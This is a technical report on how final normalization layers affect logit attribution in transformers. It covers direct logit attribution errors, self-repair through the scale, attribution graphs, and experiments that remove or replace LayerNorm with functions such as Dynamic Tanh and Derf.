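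*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether confidence neurons explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models. For each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-block neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten with the most uniform effect on the logits. The selected neurons largely overlapped between base and post-trained models, and the overlapping neurons had similar output weights. The researchers concluded that confidence neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence. But the comparison covers only output weights, and post-training could still change how strongly the same neurons activate.

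## Splitting logits into parts when the final normalization is nonlinear

Researchers often explain a prediction by splitting a logit into one part for each component that writes to the residual stream. Confidence neurons complicate this method because they act mainly through the normalization scale. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, but normalization divides it by a number that depends on all of them together. Researchers usually treat that number as a constant. The parts then add up to the logit, but a single part can differ considerably from how much the logit would change if that component were removed.

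### Direct logit attribution step by step

Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point. Direct logit attribution does something similar for single components, such as an attention head, a feed-forward block or the token embedding.

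The first step is to write the final residual stream as the sum of everything that the components added to it:

$$r=c_1+c_2+\dots+c_m .$$

The second step is to fold the linear parts of the normalization into the unembedding matrix $W_U$. As before, let $P$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean, $G$ the diagonal matrix of gains and $\beta$ the shift, and write $s(r)$ for the normalization scale. With LayerNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

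$$\ell_t=\Bigl[W_U\Bigl(\frac{G\,P\,r}{s(r)}+\beta\Bigr)\Bigr]_t=\frac{w_t\cdot r}{s(r)}+b_t ,$$

where the readout vector $w_t$ is row $t$ of $W_UGP$ and the constant $b_t$ is entry $t$ of $W_U\beta$. This step is exact. The only nonlinear operation left is the division by $s(r)$.

The third step is to hold $s(r)$ at the value that the model computed for this input. Each component then receives the part

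$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c)=\frac{w_t\cdot c}{s(r)} ,$$

and the parts of all the components, together with $b_t$, add up to $\ell_t$. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains why this works. Treating the standard deviation as a constant makes LayerNorm linear without changing its output on the input in question.

Suppose the final residual stream is (1, 2, 3), the sum of components (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 2), and a logit equals the third coordinate after LayerNorm, with gains of 1 and no shift. LayerNorm subtracts the stream's mean, 2, and divides by its standard deviation, 0.816, so the logit is 1.22. To split the logit, subtract each component's own mean, which leaves third coordinates of 0.33 and 0.67. Dividing both by 0.816 gives parts of 0.41 and 0.82, which add up to the logit apart from rounding. Without the centering, the parts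 would be 1.22 and 2.45, and their total of 3.67 would be three times the logit.

Two other mistakes make the sum wrong. Applying the whole LayerNorm to each component, including the shift, adds the shift once per component instead of once in total. Computing a new scale for each component gives them all the same length, regardless of how much each one wrote to the residual stream.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, can do the folding when it loads a model. Its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has a function for this, with separate options for the biases and the centering.

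RMSNorm has no shift and no centering, so $w_t$ is row $t$ of $W_UG$ and $b_t$ is zero. Centering the weights of an RMSNorm model would change its predictions, because the component along the uniform vector contributes to both the logits and the scale.

Models that normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream, such as OLMo 2, need one more step. A head's contribution is its output multiplied by the gain of its block's normalization and divided by the scale, which is fixed at its value for that token. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an error caused by skipping this step in OLMo 3 7B. The researchers added up the raw outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the embedding along a direction associated with refusing requests. The total was 3.05 times what the stream contained, because the raw outputs were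 larger than the normalized ones the model had added. Their automatic check missed the error because it rejected only ratios below 0.90.

### Where the error comes from

The direct effect of a component is the logit with the component minus the logit without it, where the second logit uses a new scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}_t(c)=\frac{w_t\cdot r}{s(r)}-\frac{w_t\cdot(r-c)}{s(r-c)} .$$

Splitting the first numerator into $w_t\cdot c$ and $w_t\cdot(r-c)$ gives

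$$\mathrm{DE}_t(c)=\underbrace{\frac{w_t\cdot c}{s(r)}}_{\mathrm{DLA}_t(c)}+\;w_t\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac1{s(r)}-\frac1{s(r-c)}\right).$$

Direct logit attribution keeps the first term and drops the second, which describes how the component changes the scale for everything else in the stream. If $\ell'$ is the logit without the component, leaving out the constant $b_t$, the dropped term equals

$$\ell'\left(\frac{s(r-c)}{s(r)}-1\right).$$

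The error is thus the remaining logit multiplied by the relative change in the scale.

In a two-dimensional example with RMSNorm, the component is $c=(0,4)$, the rest of the stream is (3, 0), and the logit is the first coordinate after normalization. The full stream (3, 4) has length 5 and a root mean square of $5/\sqrt2\approx3.54$, so the logit is 3/3.54, or 0.85. The component's first coordinate is zero, so its attribution is 0. Without the component, the stream is (3, 0), the scale is 2.12 and the logit is 1.41. The component's direct effect is therefore 0.85 − 1.41, or about −0.57, a 40% reduction in the logit caused entirely by the larger scale.

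Conversely, attribution can be nonzero for a component whose direct effect is zero. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and the component is (1, 0). Attribution assigns the component a third of the logit, or 0.47, but removing it leaves (2, 0), which RMSNorm maps to the same output as (3, 0).

### When the error is small

The change in scale depends on the component's length and on its angle to the stream. Let $\rho=\|c\|/\|r\|$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $c$ and $r$ (both centered, in the case of LayerNorm). If $\varepsilon$ is negligible,

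$$\frac{s(r-c)}{s(r)}=\sqrt{1-2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2} .$$

Suppose a component is a tenth as long as the stream and has an attribution of 0.5, and the logit without it is 10. If the component is perpendicular to the stream, the ratio of the stream's length without it to the length with it is 1.005, and the error is 0.05. If it has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream, the ratio is 0.985 and the error is −0.15, so the direct effect is 0.35 instead of 0.5. The error is this large because the 1.5% change in scale applies to a logit twenty times as large as the attribution.

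The error is therefore small if the component is short compared with the stream and nearly perpendicular to it, or if little of the logit remains without the component. The same formula holds for the margin between two tokens, with $w_t-w_{t'}$ in place of $w_t$, so a change in scale barely affects a margin that is close to zero without the component.

The error for a single logit also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes $\ell'$ and therefore the error. Margins avoid this problem, as do logits with their mean over the vocabulary subtracted.

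The exact direct effect takes little extra computation. Given $\|r\|$ and the attribution, computing the new scale requires only $r\cdot c$ and $\|c\|$ for each component, without another pass through the model. Researchers usually hold the scale fixed so that the parts sum to the logit.

### What a fixed scale is good for

Direct effects generally do not sum to the logit. In the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), removing (3, 0) lowers the logit from 0.85 to 0, so its direct effect is 0.85, but the two direct effects sum to 0.28, not 0.85. Attribution gives 0.85 and 0, which do sum to the logit. It measures how much each component contributed to the numerator of the logit that the model actually computed. The direct effect compares that logit with the one computed from a stream that lacks the component.

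In an RMSNorm model, a fixed scale is also enough to determine which of two tokens ranks higher after removing a component $c$. The true margin without $c$ is $(w_t-w_{t'})\cdot(r-c)$ divided by $s(r-c)$. Subtracting $c$'s attribution from the original margin gives the same numerator divided by $s(r)$. Both scales are positive, so the two results have the same sign. With LayerNorm, the constants $b_t$ and $b_{t'}$ do not change with the scale, so the prediction can fail when the margin is small.

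*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the margin between two answer labels in this way. It folds RMSNorm's gain into the readout and divides the contributions of the embedding, every head and every feed-forward block by the root mean square of the full residual stream. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct swing in the margin and 46 carried 80%. In SmolLM3, eight heads carried half and 45 carried 80%. This method credits the component that wrote a contribution last, even if it only passed on information from earlier heads. The paper traces those earlier steps separately by intervening on the model.

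Adding up the parts and comparing the sum with the total is a useful check on the arithmetic. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which further divides each part among learned features, gives an example in which the attributions sum to 0.04 more than the exact margin of 4.31 logits. But close agreement does not mean that each part is near the direct effect, because the parts add up to the total however much each component changes the scale.

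Some applications need only relative contributions, which do not depend on a shared scale. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the logits of a vision-language model into contributions from image regions. During training, the model's reward is the share of these contributions that comes from regions people have marked as relevant. The paper's main derivation leaves out the normalization for simplicity. For a single generated token, the final scale cancels when the share is computed. It does not cancel completely when the method adds the contribution maps of several tokens, because each token has its own scale.

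### Gradients and sums in order

The Jacobian of the normalization offers another way to divide a logit. With $\varepsilon$ neglected and $u=r/\|r\|$, the gradient of the logit with respect to the stream in an RMSNorm model is

$$\nabla\ell_t=\frac{1}{s(r)}\bigl(w_t-u\,(u\cdot w_t)\bigr).$$

Direct logit attribution uses only the gradient's first term, $w_t/s(r)$, so a component's score includes a contribution from its projection onto the stream $r$, which only changes the length of $r$. The inner product $\nabla\ell_t\cdot c$ removes that contribution. But the gradient is perpendicular to $r$, so the corrected scores of all the components sum to zero, whatever the logit is.

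In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in video classifiers built from state-space models, which process a sequence step by step and, like transformers, write to a residual stream. Over the range of logits they observed, the component along the stream made up 32% to 44% of the readout direction. Using the gradient at the final stream would have removed this component, but the gradient is reliable only for small changes. The median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%.

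Their solution is to average the gradient over the straight path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. The inner product of this average with the block's output equals the change in the normalized logit across the block, which is the difference between two successive logit lens readings. The first reading plus all these differences equals the final logit, and the differences take the changing scale into account.

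The following table compares the four methods in the two-dimensional example, where the initial stream is (3, 0) and a later block outputs (0, 4).

| Method | Part of (3, 0) | Part of (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Direct effect | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |
| Gradient at the final stream | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Change as each is added in order | 1.41 | −0.57 | 0.85 |

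The last method's result depends on the order in which the vectors are added. If (0, 4) came first, its part would be 0 and the part of (3, 0) would be 0.85, as in direct logit attribution. A network's blocks have a natural order, but the heads within one attention block do not. In the work of Trędowicz and colleagues, the path average is exact only for the final normalization. They do not trace how later blocks respond to a block's output.

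*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts with the Jacobian of the final RMSNorm, then replaces it with the identity matrix to get a simpler score for each head. This drops the division by the scale, which affects all heads at a position equally. It also drops the projection, whose effect on each head depends on how much of the head's output points along the residual stream vector, so the simplified scores can rank heads differently from scores based on the Jacobian.

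### The size of the error in GPT-2 Small

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured how far attribution and direct effect differ in practice. The researchers computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute direct effect:

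$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_i|\mathrm{DLA}_i-\mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\mathrm{DE}_i|} .$$

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The last model divides by a fixed number instead of a standard deviation, so attribution and direct effect have the same formula and the difference between them must be zero. The measured zero confirms that the calculation was correct. The confidence intervals of the other two models overlap widely, so there is little evidence that ordinary fine-tuning made the error worse.

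An error of 49% means that attribution is a poor estimate of the size of a head's direct effect, but it could still pick out the right heads. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 1.0 and 0.2 and attributions of 0.6 and 0.4. The differences add up to 0.6 and the direct effects to 1.2, so the error is 50%, but attribution still ranks the first head above the second. The researchers did not report how often the rankings agree. They found no consistent proportion between attribution and direct effect, so multiplying every attribution by the same number would not correct the error.

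The measurement covers the attention heads of one small LayerNorm model and uses single logits instead of margins. The derivation also applies to RMSNorm. The size of the error depends on how long the components are and how they align with the stream, so it could be quite different in a larger model.

### Attribution patching did not improve

The same Jacobian matters for attribution patching, a different method with a similar name. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two related prompts and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. The change in the output shows how much the copied vector matters. Doing this for every layer and position takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient:

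$$\Delta\approx\nabla f(x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot(x_{\text{clean}}-x_{\text{corrupted}}) .$$

Here $f$ measures the output, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the copied vector and $x_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the vector it replaces.

Normalization can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose the logit is the first coordinate after RMSNorm and patching changes the stream from (3, 0) to (0, 3). At (3, 0), the readout vector (1, 0) points along the stream, so the gradient and the estimated change are both zero, but the logit falls from 1.41 to 0. Interpretability researchers had therefore regarded LayerNorm as a major cause of errors in attribution patching.

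*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this with 480 prompts in which a model must identify the recipient of an action. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The researchers patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work poorly, and summed the absolute errors over the token positions. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the errors. The average change per layer, measured in normalized logit difference between the two names, was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, where a positive number would have meant smaller errors.

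The Jacobian argument is correct for a single normalization, but a vector patched in the middle of a model also passes through attention and feed-forward blocks, whose softmax and activation functions are nonlinear. The researchers conclude that these nonlinearities probably limit the method. Their test covers one task in one small model, and the fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm could have made the other nonlinearities more of a problem. The result does not contradict the 49% error of direct logit attribution, because only the normalization and the unembedding lie between the final stream and the logits.

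### Self-repair through the scale

A changed scale also affects experiments that remove components from a running model. Removing an attention head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies this phenomenon, called self-repair, across several model families. In many cases later heads or neurons compensate for the missing output, but the final normalization can also do so, even though it does not respond to the head's task.

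Rushing and Nanda call the quantity with the original scale the "direct effect", while this report calls it direct logit attribution. They define self-repair as the observed change in the logit minus the change in the head's attribution. If replacing a head's output lowers its attribution from 0.5 to 0 and lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They also center the logits so that their average over the vocabulary is zero.

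To isolate the scale, they consider a head whose output reaches only the final normalization. Let $S$ be the scale before the intervention and $S'$ the scale after it. Then

$$\Delta\ell=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA} .$$

For complete removal, this is the earlier error formula rearranged. If the scale falls, the first term enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token leads another by 10 logits, the head contributes 1 logit to this lead, and removing the head gives $S/S'=1.02$. The lead changes by 0.20 − 1.02 = −0.82 logits, whereas it would change by −1 if the scale stayed fixed. The 2% fall in scale therefore offsets almost a fifth of the head's lost contribution.

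Removing the head's output lowers the scale when that output points partly along the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common when a head strongly supports the correct token, because other components probably support it too. They examined one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M on the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. The scale fell for all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, for 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and for 90.66% when they replaced it with its output on unrelated text.

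Pythia 160M gives an especially clear test because its attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel. No feed-forward block follows the heads in the last layer, so only the final LayerNorm can compensate when a head's output is removed. Zeroing the output of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's attribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and in many layers, the changed scale compensates for around 30% of a head's attribution on average. They sometimes describe this as 30% of the self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's attribution. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could mean that the scale compensates fully on three tokens in ten and not at all on the rest. Without these restrictions, the averages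 were too extreme to interpret, and they present the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

They recommend either avoiding replacement with zero, which changes the length of the stream most, or keeping the normalization scale fixed during the intervention. Fixing the scale removes this source of self-repair, but the result then applies to a modified model.

Whether the root mean square is recomputed or kept at its original value can matter a great deal when an intervention removes very large activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests both options in models that combine standard attention with a variant that needs less compute. The researchers set the top four coordinates to zero at the input of every standard attention layer. In a model with 340 million parameters, the average score on four tasks fell from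 28.91% to 4.49% with the recomputed value, but only to 15.23% with the original value. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the original value did more harm, with an average of 22.27% compared with 28.91% for the recomputed value. Keeping the original value therefore does not always reduce the damage.

### Frozen scales in attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to the whole computation on a prompt with attribution graphs. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. The features become the graph's nodes, and each edge's weight measures how much one feature contributes to a later feature or to a logit.

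These contributions add up only if everything between two features is linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights and all the normalization scales at their values on the prompt. They also add correction terms for the transcoders' errors. The resulting replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge to feature $t$ is

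$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the later feature's input with respect to $a_s$, with attention weights, scales and feed-forward outputs held constant. The incoming edges sum to that input.

The graph can be exact on the prompt and still mispredict what happens when a feature changes. If an intervention makes the stream 10% longer, the next normalization shrinks the stream's other contents by about 9%, which a graph with fixed scales does not represent. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The fixed attention weights or the transcoders could also have caused these deviations, so the deviations do not measure the error due to fixing the scales.

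Later papers treat the scale the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) detaches the scales and attention weights from the gradient computation and calls the resulting direct effects exact, which is true within the replacement model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same in Gemma 3 4B. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image-generating diffusion model and stores only LayerNorm's scale. It recomputes the mean after every intervention because subtracting the mean is already linear.

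An analysis that holds attention weights fixed doesn't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting each attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's. If a normalization comes before the query and key matrices, they first apply a linear approximation of it to the feature vectors.

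This extension explains attention weights but still does not trace changes in the scale. Those changes matter for attention because each key position has its own scale. If a feature makes one token's vector longer, dividing by the scale weakens all the other features at that position, and a head may attend to that token less even when the feature's own term in the score is zero.

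## What happens when the normalization is removed or replaced

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs treat the normalization scale as fixed, although the model recomputes it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* fixed the scale in the model too, by fine-tuning the four GPT-2 models until they worked without dividing by each vector's standard deviation. Other groups have trained transformers from scratch with a simpler function in place of LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Both kinds of experiment test how much a transformer depends on having its vectors on a sphere.

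### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 one layer at a time

The replacement keeps the parts of LayerNorm that are already linear. For a token vector $x$ with mean $\mu$, it computes

$$y=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{\bar\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over the tokens in a training batch. Every token has the same divisor, so the map is affine and folds into the next weight matrix, as BatchNorm does at inference. With $\bar\sigma=0.816$, gains of 1 and no shift, the vector (1, 2, 3) still becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22), but (10, 20, 30) becomes (−12.2, 0, 12.2). The outputs still have zero mean, but their lengths can now differ.

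Removing every normalization at once damages the model beyond repair. The normalizations were therefore removed one at a time during fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The normalization before each attention block was split in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because removing these separately was more stable.

GPT-2 Small has 37 normalizations if the query-key and value normalizations in each layer are counted separately. The normalization before the first feed-forward block was removed at step 20, and those before the other 11 were removed one at a time, every two steps. The query-key normalizations were removed next, then the value normalizations, and the final one before the unembedding was removed at step 104. Each removal froze $\bar\sigma$ at its current value. Fine-tuning continued to step 300 and used about 157 million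 tokens in total. GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many parameters, took 800 steps, or about 413 million tokens.

A fixed divisor passes differences in length on to the next block, which can make this fine-tuning unstable. To even out the lengths, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb E\bigl[(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of token $i$'s vector at the final normalization, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The term $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_i$ over all tokens except the first token and end-of-text tokens, whose vectors are unusually long in GPT-2. The penalty still applies to those tokens, so it pulls their standard deviations towards $\hat\sigma$. An early version of the procedure without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

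### The cost in prediction loss

Further training on OpenWebText changes the loss by itself, so the researchers also fine-tuned a control version of each model that kept LayerNorm, using the same number of steps. The table shows the average loss per token on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, a broad collection of text and code.

| Model | OpenWebText: original / control / without LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original / control / without LayerNorm |
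|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 / 3.013 / 3.080 | 2.790 / 2.811 / 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 / 2.739 / 2.764 | 2.539 / 2.572 / 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 / 2.624 / 2.638 | 2.435 / 2.507 / 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 / 2.480 / 2.505 | 2.374 / 2.382 / 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.01 to 0.07 relative to the control on both datasets. For GPT-2 XL on OpenWebText, the loss rose by 0.025, which corresponds to about 2.6% higher perplexity. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

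On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, while the original had 2.44. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the difference. To raise the average this far, their tokens must have had a mean loss of over 400,000. The median loss over all tokens was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The extreme losses began at tokens or token combinations that did not occur in OpenWebText, such as a form feed after a line break. They continued through much of the following text and reached 5 million for a single token.

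Losses this large are possible because nothing now limits the length of the final vector. LayerNorm puts that vector on an ellipsoid, so the unembedding weights limit the gap between any two logits. This also limits the loss on a token, which is at most the gap between the highest logit and the correct token's logit, plus $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$. With a fixed divisor, a final vector a thousand times as long produces gaps about a thousand times as large.

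The filtered Pile excludes every sequence containing a token missing from the researchers' OpenWebText sample. The missing tokens include the tab and the double line break, which are common in code and ordinary documents, so the small gaps in the table apply only to text that resembles the fine-tuning data. GPT-2 Large had no such extreme average, but its gap to the control was still 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 0.009 on the filtered one.

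### What changed inside the models

The clearest internal change in GPT-2 Medium is in the length of the first token's vector. In the original model, attention in layer 3 lengthens that vector from about 500 to about 3,600, close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The penalty encourages this, but the same change occurred in experiments without it.

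Attention sinks decreased much less than length did. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Sun and colleagues found a similar result in 7-billion-parameter models, where they shrank massive activations but most of the sinks remained.

GPT-2 Medium also became more confident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but this is probably a misprint for 0.019, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the calibration error nearly doubled.

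In GPT-2 XL, these changes were much smaller. The calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025, and entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381. The control's entropy fell further, to 2.358, so fine-tuning alone could explain the drop at this size.

Confidence neurons account for some of the drop in entropy when LayerNorm is removed from GPT-2 Medium, because they act mainly through the normalization scale, which is then fixed. The same three confidence neurons ranked as the strongest in all three versions of the model and kept their long output vectors. Setting their activations to their averages lowered entropy by more than 3% in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Entropy was about 12% lower in that version than in the original, so these three neurons cannot account for the whole drop.

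Confidence neurons also do not explain the higher loss. In the GPT-2 Small control, averaging out the three strongest confidence neurons lowered entropy to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but a loss gap of about 0.06 remained.

### Whether GPT-2 was using LayerNorm

The small loss gaps in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* support the claim that a trained GPT-2 model can learn to predict familiar text almost as well without LayerNorm. They don't establish the broader conclusion the paper draws from them, that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling," because fine-tuning changed all the weights, and the new weights may perform functions that LayerNorm performed before.

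The same experiments suggest that the original models relied on LayerNorm. Removing every normalization at once ruined them, and removing even one typically made the loss jump until further training brought it down. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium regulated entropy through the final LayerNorm. The long first-token vector also suggests that the models relied on LayerNorm, because later blocks learned to work with inputs that it had already shortened.

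The result is even weaker evidence about whether models need LayerNorm during training, since the fine-tuning started from weights learned with it. The procedure was also fragile. Gradients sometimes exploded, most often when the value normalizations were being removed, and tuning the training settings for the larger models took a lot of compute.

These removal experiments cover LayerNorm models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers leave newer models to future work. They are optimistic about larger models because the amount of fine-tuning data grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The equivalent change in an RMSNorm model would be to replace the root mean square with a constant. Massive activations could make this difficult, because dividing by a constant would not shrink them relative to other tokens' activations before they reach the next block.

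### Dynamic Tanh bounds each coordinate separately

An elementwise function can replace normalization from the start of training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found one in *Transformers without Normalization* by plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained transformers for images and speech. The points for any single token lie on a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$. Tokens with large coordinates tend to have a large $\sigma$ and therefore a flatter line. In deeper layers, the lines for all tokens together often form an S-shaped curve, with about 99% of the points in its nearly straight middle.

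Zhu and colleagues imitated this curve with a function they call Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_j=\gamma_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+\beta_j .$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ is one learned number for the whole layer. During training, $\alpha$ stayed close to the inverse of the standard deviation computed over all the layer's activations. It therefore adjusts to the layer's overall scale but not to individual tokens.

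Before the gain and shift, DyT's outputs lie inside a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, so they can have any length below $\sqrt d$. The next table compares DyT, at its usual starting value of $\alpha=0.5$, with RMSNorm on three inputs that have the same direction.

| Input | RMSNorm | DyT | Length after DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (0.05, 0.10, 0.15) | 0.19 |
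| (1, 2, 3) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (0.46, 0.76, 0.91) | 1.27 |
| (10, 20, 30) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | 1.73 |

DyT scales small inputs by a roughly common factor, so it approximately preserves their directions and relative lengths, but it keeps little more than the sign of each coordinate for large inputs.

A short calculation relates the two functions. Coordinate $j$ of RMSNorm's output is

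$$\sqrt d\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{x_j^2+h^2}},\qquad h^2=\sum_{k\ne j}x_k^2 .$$

If $h$ were constant, this would be the S-shaped curve that division by the length produced in the XOR example. In RMSNorm, $h$ depends on the rest of the token's vector, and an elementwise function leaves out that dependence. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates. It also proposes DyISRU, a related function based on the inverse square root that affects outliers more like normalization does.

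The decoupling makes spike tokens less similar. After RMSNorm, the two spike tokens in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.998. DyT with $\alpha=0.5$ maps their two coordinates of 1,000 to 1 and their many coordinates of ±1 to ±0.46. This lowers the cosine similarity to about 0.002, so the next block can easily tell the tokens apart.

This removes one way in which spikes help attention sinks to form, but sinks still appear. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that replacing RMSNorm with DyT in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the largest activations, while attention remained concentrated, though less so. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DyT model had more sinks than its baseline, so the two results conflict on whether DyT weakens sinks.

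DyT simplifies some analyses because each output coordinate depends on only one input coordinate. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of small language models, uses DyT to make the Jacobian of a feed-forward block practical to compute. But DyT doesn't make direct logit attribution exact, because the final logits become weighted sums of $\tanh$ values, and the $\tanh$ of a sum is not the sum of the $\tanh$ values.

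### How well the replacements train

The largest test of DyT used Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues report final training losses of 1.60, 1.54, 1.50 and 1.45 with DyT, and 1.59, 1.53, 1.50 and 1.45 with RMSNorm. Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were the same to three decimal places at every size. These results show that a language model can train well without fixing the length of its activation vectors, and they are much stronger evidence about large models than the experiments that removed normalization from GPT-2.

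The language models needed more adjustment than the others. Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the token embeddings and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$, which had to be smaller in wider models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.8 for attention and 0.2 elsewhere. In the largest model, it was 0.2 for attention and 0.05 elsewhere. DyT shortened the smallest model's running time by about 8%.

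The nonlinearity of $\tanh$ is essential to DyT. When Zhu and colleagues replaced $\tanh$ with the identity function, leaving only multiplication by $\alpha$, two vision transformers reached accuracies of 58.5% and 61.0% and then diverged. A similar linear map was enough to replace LayerNorm in GPT-2 after the model had been trained with it, so normalization seems to matter more for learning the weights than for using them. This comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. In preliminary experiments, DyT also did not replace BatchNorm well in residual CNNs.

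*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for a better function than $\tanh$. It finds that the function should be roughly centered on zero, respond to small inputs, be monotonic, and limit large values, though it can be unbounded if it grows slowly enough. In a vision transformer, the slow-growing, unbounded function $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(x^2+1)$ reached 82.1% accuracy, while the faster-growing $\operatorname{sign}(x)|x|^{2/3}$ failed to train. A linear function also failed, but clipping it at −1 and 1 gave 82.2%, almost the same as LayerNorm's 82.3%.

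Their best function, Derf, uses the error function, a rescaled form of the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x_j+s)+\beta_j,\qquad \mathrm{erf}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt .$$

The learned number $s$ moves the curve sideways. Like DyT, Derf confines each coordinate to an interval and leaves the vector's length free.

| Model and measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
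|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, accuracy (higher is better) | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Image generator DiT-XL, distance from real images (lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| DNA model Caduceus, accuracy (higher is better) | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, validation loss (lower is better) | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

An inverse-square-root curve of the DyISRU type imitates normalization more closely than Derf does, but it reached 82.3% in the vision transformer, half a point below Derf.

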